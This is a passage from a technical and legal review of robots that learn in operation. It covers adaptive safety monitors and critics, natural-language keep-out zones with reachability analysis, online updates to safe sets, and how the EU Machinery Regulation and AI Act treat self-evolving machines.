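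The proposed remedy resembles Neural-Fly's frozen features. The monitor's network stays fixed except for its last layer, which changes after each run but is pulled towards its original values. In the recorded runs, the updated monitor ranked failures better than the fixed one for all four models. This is bounded learning applied to the monitor, and it requires a person or another system to label how each run ended. The monitor can learn to detect a new kind of failure only after training on examples of it, so it may miss the earliest ones.

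*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis by Chen and Nan (2026), reverses FARL's arrangement by freezing the task policy and letting the safety critic and recovery policy keep learning. The critic leaves low-risk actions unchanged, makes small corrections at moderate risk and hands over to the recovery policy at high risk. In simulation, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 59% to 29% in a medium-sized maze and from 65% to 41% in a large one. For an arm reaching past an obstacle, collisions fell from 70 in 100 episodes to none. When the task was lifting an object over a wall, the number of collision-free runs rose from 9 to 130 out of 150.

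These large improvements suggest that a critic can usefully learn in operation. But the policy was frozen, so the critic never had to keep up with one that was still learning. Like the policies that Gadipudi and colleagues trained behind a filter, the critic may also run short of dangerous examples to learn from as it improves.

### Recalibrating the monitor

The simplest response to an update is to recalibrate. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a paper from outside robotics, states that conformal methods require the policy to stay fixed during calibration and use, and that any update requires a new calibration with fresh data. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) calls periodic recalibration the standard remedy when engineers update a software agent. This is easy for the parcel arm, since 19 successful runs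 take about two minutes at ten picks a minute. But a fleet that receives a new policy every few minutes, like AgiBot's, would spend much of its time recalibrating.

Engineers can sometimes reuse old runs by changing how much each one counts. Suppose the old policy used a fast grip in five of 50 calibration runs, and the new policy uses it half the time. Each fast run should then count five times as much as before, and each slow run a little over half as much. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) uses such reweighting to approximately restore the conditions for a valid guarantee. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) addresses the same problem for several interacting agents.

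In the example, though, five runs now carry half the total weight. If the new policy uses a grip that the old one never tried, no old run can represent it. To compute the weights, engineers must also know how likely each behaviour is under both policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies this as the main practical obstacle when there are many variables, as is normal for a robot with cameras.

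Other methods adjust without information about what has changed. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) uses new data without labelled outcomes. It states that conformal guarantees often fail under even slight shifts, and that no method can restore them in general. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives the policy a running measure of uncertainty so that its actions can change as conditions do. It also notes that an earlier method for tracking uncertainty had been tested only where past decisions don't affect later data. A robot's decisions do affect later data, because moving a cup changes what the camera sees next.

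Recalibrating STAC on successful runs restores only the limit on false alarms. To measure how often it misses failures, engineers need to observe failures of the updated policy, which takes longer as the policy improves. If the monitor catches all 30 of 30 observed failures, its true miss rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence. A policy that fails in 3% of runs needs about 1,000 runs to produce 30 failures. One that fails once in 10,000 picks needs about 300,000 picks, which would take the parcel arm 500 hours.

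Provoking failures is quicker. Li and colleagues add noise to a policy in simulation and record what goes wrong. Their method would work on every new version of the policy and could be part of its release test. Engineers could then retrain the critic on the failures it missed. The result would still depend on how closely the provoked failures resemble those the new policy will produce in operation.

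## Hazards that are only discovered where the robot works

A warehouse may tape off a wet patch for an hour, or a family may keep a glass vase on the floor, and no designer could have written either hazard into a filter beforehand. A robot's range sensor also can't distinguish a coffee spill or an expensive rug from ordinary floor. The robot can avoid these hazards only if somebody points them out, so several research groups have built robots that accept new safety constraints in ordinary language while they work.

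### From a warning to a forbidden zone

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, describe a system of this kind for wheeled robots. One of their test instructions was "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". The system handles it as follows:

1. A vision-language model called OWLv2, which finds objects from a description, draws a box around the taped area in the camera image.
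2. The system uses the camera's depth readings to project the box onto a map of the floor. It ignores points beyond a set distance, because a box often includes free floor in the background.
3. It adds the projected area to the failure set, which contains the states the robot must never enter. The walls and furniture on the robot's map are already in this set.
4. It recalculates the states from which the robot can no longer avoid the failure set.
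5. The robot's ordinary planner keeps steering until the robot reaches the edge of those states. A safety controller then steers it away.

The planner stays the same, but the robot acquires the constraint on site, so a mistake in the first two steps becomes a mistake in the safety controller.

### How reachability analysis finds the point of no return

The fourth step uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating which states lead to failure whatever the robot does. It gives every state s a value:

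V(s) = min{ h(s), max V(next state) }

Here h(s) is the robot's present distance from the failure set, and the maximum is over all the actions it could take. V(s) is therefore the smallest distance the robot will have from that set if it takes the best possible actions to avoid it from now on.

Suppose a robot is crossing a tiled floor at two tiles per step and can cut its speed by one each step. If it starts four tiles from a spill, it moves two tiles, then one, and stops one tile short, so V = 1. If it starts three tiles away, it moves two, then one, and ends up in the spill, so V = 0.

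A computer starts with the value of h at every state and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Santos and colleagues also include a disturbance that pushes the robot in the worst direction at every moment. The result is a recoverable set like the one a backup controller needs, but unlike an ellipsoid, it can follow the outline of an irregular zone. The method requires a lot of computation because, with 100 grid points per variable, a robot described by its position and heading has a million states, and one with six variables has a trillion.

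### Trials with a gym mat, a rug and caution tape

Santos and colleagues compared four versions of their robot in two simulated homes. One home had a workout area to avoid, and the other had a rug in a hallway.

| Version | Uses the instruction | Has the safety controller | Workout area | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with map | No | No | Entered | Drove over |
| Planner with map and safety controller | No | Yes | Entered | Drove over |
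| Planner with instruction | Yes | No | Collided | Drove over |
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Avoided | Avoided |

In the third version, giving the planner the new zone was not enough. In the workout scene, the robot found no way around and collided, and in the hallway it slowed down but still crossed the rug. In the full system, the safety controller was in control for 24% of the trip in the first home and 62% in the second.

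Santos and colleagues then tested three of the versions on a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, with caution tape on the floor. The planner with only a map drove through the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. The planner with the instruction hit an obstacle. The full system avoided both the tape and the obstacles and took 26.2 seconds. These trials show that the method can work, but they report one outcome for each version and scene, without a count of repeated runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

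### The seconds before a new zone takes effect

In the workout scene, the reachability calculation took 3 seconds, long enough for the simulated robot to travel 3 metres at its top speed of 1 metre per second. Santos and colleagues tried giving the instruction 6, 9 and 12 seconds into the trip. The instruction given at 12 seconds came too late for the robot to stay out of the zone completely, and the controller could only steer it out as fast as possible.

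The calculation starts from the previous values, which is faster than starting from nothing because a new spill affects only the states around it. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that this shortcut, called warm-starting, may mark too many states as unsafe but never too few. In their examples, it was 1.6 times faster than the standard calculation. Bajcsy reports a larger gain for a car-like robot in the lecture slides *Updating Safety Online*. The full calculation took 51.7 seconds, warm-starting took 12.5 seconds, and updating only the affected states took 0.9 seconds.

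Bajcsy's robot, however, treats everything it has not yet seen as an obstacle and marks floor as free only once its camera shows that it is. If an update is late, the robot waits. A spill needs the opposite update, which removes floor the robot already treats as free. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) shows that if the old safe set was cautious, every step of the calculation keeps it safe, but if it contained dangerous states, each step only makes it less unsafe. Until the calculation finishes, the robot may keep driving even when it can no longer avoid the spill.

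The simplest precaution is to stop during the calculation, which a wheeled robot can usually do. The simulated robot could not, because its minimum speed was 0.1 metres per second. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes a similar stopgap for a robot that meets stronger disturbances than its designers assumed. The robot immediately shrinks its safe set to a region where the old assumptions still hold, and stays there until the new set is ready. This region tends to be much smaller than safety requires, but the robot needs it only briefly.

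Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, avoid the long calculation. At every control step, their filter simulates a sample of possible manoeuvres a short time ahead and picks a safe one. This takes 2 to 10 milliseconds, but they give up the formal guarantee that a robot with a safe move now will still have one later.

### Hazards in the wrong place, and hazards missed

The exact and fast calculations both depend on the zone being correct. Santos and colleagues compared the zones their system inferred with the true ones. When the instruction named the "floormat and weights", the inferred zone had 0.83 times the area of the true zone, so it left at least 17% of the true zone open. When the instruction named the "exercise station", the inferred zone had 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. They attribute the missing parts mainly to the distance limit and found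 that these gaps did little harm in practice, because the robot depends mostly on what it detects nearby.

Feng and colleagues retested this perception method in simulation, replacing the reachability calculation with their own filter. When told to keep out of something, such as a rug or a swimming pool, the robot disobeyed in six of 20 runs. In nine, it ran out of time because oversized zones blocked its way. Their own system, which traces an object's outline instead of drawing a box, obeyed the instruction in all 20 runs and ran out of time for the same reason in one. Bansal worked on both systems, which makes an unfair comparison less likely, but the simulated robot had noise-free sensors and knew its position perfectly.

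On a real robot, errors in the position estimate build up. If the estimate drifts by half a metre, every stored zone shifts by the same distance on the floor, and the robot can drive through the spill while staying outside the zone on its map.

Feng and colleagues handle a wider range of instructions by having GPT-4o, a language model, fill in a form with the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other eight. Asking is better than guessing, since a question takes a few seconds and a wrong rule could last for weeks. Vague instructions still made the robot less useful. With "Be extra careful near stairs" and a warning about fruit falling from trees, the robot committed no violations in ten runs but reached its goal in only six.

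Another approach trains one filter in advance to enforce many possible instructions, so that a new instruction needs no new calculation. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) did this in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* for a simulated arm that had to move a block without touching named objects. With camera images as input, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a separate test with one named object, the arm hit it in 26% of episodes if the filter had been trained with that object and in 52% if it had not. A vase in a user's home would usually be an object the filter had not been trained with. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let the user specify the situation to avoid with a picture instead of a sentence in *AnySafe*, and tested this on a real Franka arm.

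Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose models could recognise a violation after it had happened. They showed eleven vision-language models 250 images in which the robot had disturbed a protected object and 250 in which it had not. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate overall, detected 56.4% of the violations and raised false alarms on 4.8% of the harmless images. Two models detected none. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but also flagged 64% of the harmless images. A robot that relied on any of these models to detect its mistakes would either miss many of them or often stop when nothing was wrong.

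In the 2025 version of their study, Santos and colleagues call calibrating the vision-language model crucial. Engineers could, for example, enlarge every box until it covered the true hazard in 95% of test scenes. This would help with misplaced zones but make oversized ones larger, and it would not help when the model fails to draw a box at all.

### Safe sets that expand as the robot learns how it moves

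A robot's motion on site may also differ from its designers' model. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai start with a cautious safe set and relax it as the robot collects data. Before deployment, they train a safety policy on simulated robots with many different masses or speeds. In operation, the robot keeps a range of plausible values for the unknown quantity. At each step, it simulates the safety policy for values across that range and uses the worst result to decide whether the safety policy should take over. It then updates the range using its measured motion.

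Their simplest example is a car that turns at no more than 1 radian per second, so its tightest turning radius in metres equals its speed in metres per second. The engineers estimate the speed at 1.8 metres per second, but it is actually 2.0. A car that relies on the estimate expects a radius of 1.8 metres, turns too late and hits the obstacle. A car that allows for any speed from 1.2 to 2.4 plans for a radius of up to 2.4 metres and clears the obstacle, but if it never narrows that range, it swings too wide to reach its goal. A car that updates the range avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal.

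Shih and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials per condition for robot arms and a quadrotor. Updating made little difference when the starting positions were random. The table shows the share of trials without a collision when the starting positions were difficult and uncertainty about the robot's mass was at the higher of two levels.

| Simulated robot | Fixed estimate | Updated range |
|---|---|---|
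| Two-link arm | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damped joints | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

Updating helped every robot, but the undamped three-link arm still collided in most of its trials. Shih and colleagues think damping makes a good safety policy easier to learn. This suggests that the undamped arm's policy was the weak part, and a better estimate of the mass can't make up for a poor emergency manoeuvre.

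The guarantee also requires the true value to be on a finite list of candidates. Mass and speed vary continuously, so the robot can simulate only a sample of values, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. The calculation took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds per step. In one experiment, the two-link arm moved in steps of 0.1 seconds but took 0.17 seconds to recalculate, so a real arm would have to act before the calculation finished.

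Researchers had already relaxed a safe set in flight tests with simpler models. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), a flying vehicle began with a cautious bound on disturbances, collected 10 seconds of data and then flew with a less restrictive safe set. It kept checking whether the disturbances it measured still agreed with the bound. This check matters because 10 seconds of data from calm air are little help in predicting the next gust. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), a small drone's safe set grew at first, then shrank slightly when the drone encountered wind.

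Later work has tried to make relaxation more dependable. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that a robot can explore safely while its safe set expands, provided it starts in a known safe set and several other assumptions hold. *LBA-CBF* (2026) addresses robots whose dynamics can switch without any direct sign, as when a load shifts. Its filter estimates the current dynamics from the robot's recent motion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, compares the available methods and concludes that learned filters come closest to combining quick adaptation with a proper account of the robot's dynamics. These filters can still have a high failure rate, as the collisions in Tabbara and colleagues' tests show.

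### Who may tighten a constraint, and who may relax it

A cautious rule would let a robot tighten its constraints at any time but relax them only after review. Santos and colleagues' system comes close, because each instruction adds an area to the failure set and areas are never removed. The rule limits the damage from a mistaken or mischievous instruction. For example, a visiting child could keep the robot out of the kitchen but could not send it through a spill that someone else had reported.

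A robot that learns which areas to avoid also accumulates mistakes and outdated warnings. Suppose a flat has 60 square metres of open floor, and each week adds one unneeded no-go zone of 2 square metres. Half the floor would be off limits after 15 weeks, and a single zone across a doorway could close a room much sooner. Owners whose robot no longer reaches the kitchen will probably reset it, which deletes the useful constraints along with the outdated ones.

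Tightening can also create a hazard. If somebody says "Keep out of the hall" when the robot is already there, the robot is now inside its own failure set, and the controller will move it out as fast as it can, possibly towards the person who spoke. A new keep-out zone can also cover the space the robot would have used to get out of someone's way. Even a tightening therefore needs an automatic check that the robot still has a safe place to go and can get there slowly.

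An expiry time would clear old zones, but it would relax a constraint without anyone checking the floor. Feng and colleagues cap the number of active rules. If such a system dropped the oldest rule to make room, a new instruction about the sofa could remove an earlier one about the stairs.

Camera evidence could justify removing a zone, but one clear image is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a spill is still on the floor, and the camera system finds a spill in 80% of the images that contain one and never reports one that isn't there. After one image without a detection, the chance that the spill is still there is

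0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 64%

After three independent images, the probability is about 7%. But three images from the same angle under the same lamp are not independent, since whatever hid the spill in the first will probably hide it in the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) offers a more general way to keep such probabilities, which the robot updates from evidence like range measurements and bumps.

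Requiring a person to approve every relaxation makes sense for spills and vases, where somebody can look at the floor and there are only a few decisions a day. It would be impossible for Shih and colleagues' method, which may relax the safe set several times a second. Engineers there have to review the relaxation rule beforehand and set a limit that no measurement can override, as with the parcel arm's maximum braking rate. This limit also matters legally in the European Union, where the law forbids hazardous changes to a machine's settings.

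A household robot would also need to identify who is speaking. Neither Santos and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues describe a check on the speaker's identity. This is tolerable while instructions can only add constraints, and both systems keep the mapped walls and furniture in the failure set whatever anyone says. Once "You can go in there again" can remove a constraint, the robot has to distinguish the person who mopped the floor from a visitor who wants the robot out of the way. Permission to lift constraints could belong to a supervisor in a warehouse and perhaps to whoever set the constraint in a home, though that person may be asleep when the robot needs to get past.

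### What people expect of a robot that has changed

None of the language-instruction trials measured how people responded to the changed robot. Santos and colleagues assume that the person and the robot do not expect to interact physically, which excludes a resident who steps over the robot to reach the sink. Eder and colleagues argue that people can revise their expectations of a machine only through experience. This argument applies strongly here because an instruction can change a robot's route within seconds.

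Unlike the packer whose robot arm changed overnight, the person who gave the instruction knows what they asked for, but they don't know how the robot interpreted it. Someone who says "Avoid the exercise station" and sees the robot stay away from the mat will think it has understood, whether its avoidance zone covers only the mat or most of the room. A zone that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large, because the instruction may make people less careful. A parent who has told the robot to avoid the mat may let a baby lie on it, including on the part that the robot's map still shows as free.

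Other people in the building get no warning. A night-shift worker may find that the robot now passes on the left of a pillar because a colleague reported a spill on the right that afternoon. Relaxing the constraint later changes the route again without warning, which is probably worse, since by then people may have started to sit or leave things where the robot never went.

A robot could reduce these misunderstandings by showing its zones on a screen or projecting their edges onto the floor, so the speaker could correct a wrong zone before relying on it. It could also drive slowly past a newly reopened area for the first few days. To test either measure, researchers would have to let people get used to a robot, change its constraints, and record how close people came to it before and after the change. The study would have to include people who had not heard the instruction.

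## The European Union's legal limits on machines that learn

Engineers and owners have so far decided for themselves what a learning robot may change. European law will govern part of that decision from 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation binds manufacturers in every member state, and its health and safety requirements are in Annex III. In the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the European Union describes machines that work on defined tasks but can learn new actions, and cites a European Commission report that found gaps in the older rules.

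The Regulation clearly covers the parcel arm. It excludes most cars, aircraft and seagoing ships, machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, and many household appliances. It therefore does not cover Waymo's cars, and it may not cover a domestic robot, depending on whether the robot counts as a household appliance.

A robot arm that reaches the market under the old directive in December 2026 can stay on sale afterwards and may keep learning for years. Authorities can still act if it proves dangerous, because the Regulation's enforcement chapter already applies to machines approved under the directive.

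### Which learned hazards a manufacturer must foresee

Annex III starts with a risk assessment whose steps follow much the same order as those in ISO 12100. For machines that learn, the assessment must also include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The recitals also include future software updates that the manufacturer already foresees at that time.

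"Foreseeable" covers more than what the manufacturer foresaw, so failing to think about a hazard is no excuse. "Intended" is harder to apply when, for example, the manufacturer designs the parcel arm to learn faster ways of picking.

| What the arm learns to do | Foreseeable at sale? | Intended evolution? |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the bench faster | Yes, because its reward favours speed | Yes |
| Swing its elbow through the aisle | Probably | Doubtful, since the designers wanted speed and not this route |
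| Grip glass bottles too hard, after months of cartons | Yes, because forgetting is well documented | No |
| Straighten a new type of box by pressing it against the bench, where it can trap fingers | Probably not | Doubtful |

Only the faster approach clearly falls under the added duty. A court might read "intended evolution" more broadly, to include every result of learning that the manufacturer chose to build in, in which case the elbow and the bottles would also count. The manufacturer also has an ordinary duty to identify hazards the machine may generate, and a careful assessor would include the lost grip among them. By contrast, the draft revision of ISO 12100 refers to *unintended* self-evolving behaviour.

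The trapped fingers are the difficult case. What a manufacturer should have foreseen depends on the date of sale, so research published in 2028 doesn't change it for an arm sold in 2027. If such an arm meets every requirement but still presents a risk, the authorities can order the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it, but only after somebody has noticed the danger, which may be after somebody has been hurt.

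### Changes the arm may not make

Section 1.2.1 of the annex, on control systems, comes closest to a legal form of bounded learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. The control system must prevent any change to settings or rules, by the machine or an operator, that could lead to a hazardous situation. The requirement explicitly covers the machine's learning phase.

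The rule permits learning that stays harmless. Suppose the parcel arm is half a metre from the bench when the scanner detects a hand there. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so at speed v it travels

0.1v + v² / 4

before it stops. At 1 metre per second that is 0.35 metres, and at 1.2 it is 0.48 metres. If the arm teaches itself to approach at 1.3 metres per second, it needs 0.55 metres and hits the hand. A fixed cap of 1.2 metres per second, outside the learned policy, would let the arm get faster without breaking the rule in this respect.

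Other parts of section 1.2.1 cover some of the same hazards whatever their cause. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. A scanner set for last year's approach speed would do neither. The machine must not drop or eject anything it holds, so a dropped bottle is a breach even if forgetting caused the arm to lose its grip.

The annex does not define "hazardous situation". ISO 12100 defines it as one in which a person is exposed to a hazard, and the packer is exposed to the arm all day, so under that definition the rule would forbid almost any learning near people. The sensible reading is probably that learning must not make the arm do anything the risk assessment did not cover.

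The second problem is that the ban on hazardous changes doesn't mention foreseeability. An arm that learns to press boxes against the bench could break the rule even if nobody could have predicted that behavior. A manufacturer can prevent some unforeseen hazards by limiting quantities that affect many hazards, such as pressing force, but this doesn't work for every hazard.

Two general principles in the annex soften the rule. A requirement applies only if the hazard exists under conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations. If the state of the art doesn't allow the manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the machine must come as close to it as possible. The second principle may matter a great deal for learning robots, because nobody can yet prove that a large network will never learn a dangerous behavior.

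### Task, movement space and correction

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". For the parcel arm, that space might be a volume around the conveyor and the bench. The arm would then breach the limit if its elbow entered the aisle, whether or not anybody had foreseen the movement. A safety filter can enforce this limit because the robot can measure where its elbow is.

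The task is harder to define. If the manufacturer describes it as "moving boxes of up to ten kilograms from the conveyor to the bench", pressing a box against the bench to straighten it is arguably outside the task. But almost anything the arm does would count as "handling parcels". Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, also points out that the user often decides what a robot does and where, and that both change over time. Giving the robot a new hand or a software update may require a larger space. He leaves the question of how such limits can change safely to future standards.

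The machine must also be correctable at all times so that it stays inherently safe. Mahler interprets this as requiring ways to interrupt or correct harmful actions. A stop button interrupts the arm but doesn't change its learned behaviour, so in practice correction will usually mean rolling that behaviour back or, if the arm adapts from stored history, deleting some of that history.

This is harder in a fleet like AgiBot's, where a central computer sends out a new policy every few minutes. If a technician restored an old version on one robot, the next update would overwrite it. The technician would also need a way to block updates, and it should work without a network connection, since the annex requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation.

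### What people near the arm must be told

Annex III also covers the risk that a packer misreads an arm whose movements have changed through learning. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately and communicate to its operators, in a form they can understand, what it is going to do and why. If the arm signals that it is drawing back to adjust its grip, the packer has a reason not to reach into the box.

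Mahler notes that the duty to explain planned actions covers only operators, while the duty to respond covers people generally. A night-shift worker who walks past the arm may not be an operator. The duty to explain also concerns the robot's next action, and doesn't expressly require anyone to announce that the arm's behavior has changed since yesterday.

Under the same section, manufacturers are to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. A warehouse that had someone watch every attempt, as AgiBot did, would need its staff to concentrate in this way.

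### Five years of versions and one year of decisions

The European Union sets two retention periods for records. The machine must be able to keep:

- a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload
- data on how its software-based safety systems made their safety decisions, for one year after collection. This applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour.

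If engineers upload a new version of a learned person detector to the arm every night, the log will eventually cover about 1,800 versions. The decision data would show, for example, the detector's output just before the arm failed to stop.

The policy that moves the parcels performs no safety function, so neither record necessarily covers it. An update that makes the arm faster could be missing from the log of safety software even if it leaves the scanner's stopping distance too short. Section 1.1.9 partly fills this gap by separately requiring the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration. New network parameters probably count as such a change, but it is less clear that a new entry in a log of successful grips does, even though it can alter the arm's behaviour just as much.

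One year may also be too short a time to keep the data. If a person detector starts to overlook people in January 2028 and somebody is hurt in March 2029, the data from the first failures may already be gone. Both records exist solely to show authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets Annex III. Mahler expects this restriction to make the data harder to use after an accident, although other laws might require a company to disclose them.

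### Which learned parts need an outside assessor

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines and apply the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets the EU's rules. The European Parliament lists six categories for which an independent body must do the assessment. Two of them concern learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the compulsory assessment covers only the built-in system.

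The European Union's legal limits depend on whether the learned part performs a safety function, meaning that it helps carry out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it failed.

| Learned part of the parcel arm | Needs an outside assessor under these categories? |
|---|---|
| Policy that chooses grips and paths | No, unless it also performs a safety function |
| Camera system that stops the arm when it sees a person, and keeps learning | Yes |
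| Failure predictor that stops the arm to protect people from broken glass, and keeps learning | Yes |
| The same predictor, used only to save time on cleaning up | Probably not |

EU law requires outside assessment of a learned component that guards against new hazards, but not always of the learned controller most likely to create them. This matches Winther and Fredriksen's proposal to certify only the safety layer. That approach works only as well as the manufacturer's own assessment of what the learned controller might do, which no outsider has to check.

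Intertek's *When Machines Learn* (2025) calls the move to third-party assessment "a big operational change" that adds complexity. Intertek benefits from the change because it sells certification, but learning does make assessment harder in practice. If an assessor approves a person detector in January and it then learns every night, the detector that stops the arm in June will differ from the one the assessor examined.

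### The meaning of "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A narrow reading covers only machines whose behaviour can change after the sale. A broad reading also covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze, because its behaviour came from learning rather than from hand-written rules.

Intertek (2025) argues that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from machine learning itself, whenever the learning happens, and that even a frozen network will generally fall within the two categories. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* instead treats machine learning in safety functions and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. On that view, a frozen person detector has the first property but not necessarily the second, so it could fall outside both categories.

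The wording favours the narrow reading. The Regulation refers to hazards that arise during the machine's lifecycle through the evolution of its behaviour, and a frozen network doesn't evolve during that time. If every learned network were self-evolving, the lawmakers could have written only "using machine learning". The best argument for the broad reading comes from the lawmakers' reasons for the stricter treatment, which Mahler quotes as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", since a frozen network can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

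A robot with fixed parameters that adapts from stored history fits the narrow reading better than a frozen network does. Annex III refers to self-evolving "behaviour or logic", so a change in behaviour seems to be enough even if the network stays the same. A manufacturer could object that the robot only responds to a new input, as any machine does. This objection is convincing if the robot remembers where it put the last box, but much less so if it changes its grip after a week of dropping parcels.

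For the parcel arm, this affects more than certification. If a frozen policy isn't self-evolving, the provisions on self-evolving systems don't limit the arm's task and movement space or require its decision data to be kept, although the general requirements still apply.

The Commission is writing a guide to the Regulation, but the guide hasn't yet settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, the first approved chapters of the Commission's guide cover the corruption of software and two parts of section 1.2.1, including the five-year log, but not the ban on hazardous changes during learning. In October, the editorial group hadn't fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions. Ten weeks before the Regulation applied, manufacturers still had no official interpretation of its central term,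 and even the finished guide won't be legally binding.

### What changed in 2026

A learned safety component in a machine was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

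As adopted in 2024, the AI Act has two rules specifically for high-risk systems that continue to learn. The first, in Article 15, requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the arm's person detector learns from images it has labelled itself. If it misses 20 out of 100 people in dark overalls, it stores those 20 images as examples of an empty floor, and the next version may miss even more. Article 15 is among the technical requirements that the Commission must carry over.

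Under the second rule, in Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the developer specified them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For the parcel arm's person detector, the developer might document the range within which the alarm threshold can move and how engineers will test each new value.

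The Commission is not required to carry over Article 43. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition, under which a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The modification must also call for either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

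This leaves a gap for unplanned learning. If the arm starts pressing boxes against the bench and a lower force limit in its ordinary software solves the problem, the learned change isn't substantial, even though it created a new hazard. If a learned change is substantial, the person who made it must carry out a new assessment, but the European Union does not explain who that is when the change came from the machine's own learning. It could be the manufacturer who built in the learning or the warehouse where the arm gained its experience.

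### Whether the limits are workable

Manufacturers usually show that a machine is safe by following harmonised standards, which give them a legal presumption that they meet the requirements. In August 2026 none of these standards under the Machinery Regulation addressed AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, therefore gives no such presumption for a robot's learning. ISO 25785-1, which covers robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids, cannot give one either because it is still in preparation. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

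Industry's main complaint in 2026 was about duplicate rules rather than the limits on learning. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes the European Parliament as the most vocal advocate of industry's concerns in the negotiations. Parliament argued that a second layer of rules would add cost for machinery, toys, medical devices and similar products, which were already heavily regulated. The final law moved only machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements.

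The European Trade Union Confederation objects to that move. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, it gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. It fears that protection will be weaker until 2028, and that the Commission may then carry over only part of what the AI Act contained.

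The second fear seems better founded than the first. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, so moving machinery out of those requirements creates no extra delay if the Commission meets its deadline. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation requires decision records and a means of correction for machines that learn. But the unions are right that the Regulation gives safety representatives no access to those records, and it has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data.

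The confederation also worries about the definition of a "safety component". The European Union now excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as automation or better performance from its definition of a safety function. An emergency brake that detects people clearly has a safety function, while a parcel policy doesn't. However, the definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people, which could include a policy that drops boxes. Even then, as Social Europe explains, an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment, and the parcel policy does not need it.

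Manufacturers' responses will probably depend largely on cost. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and the European Union asks assessors to consider lower fees for them. A small company can avoid both the assessor and the argument over the term "self-evolving" by using a conventional scanner to stop its arm and letting only the parcel policy learn. It would still have to show that no learned change could make the arm move too fast for the scanner to stop it in time.
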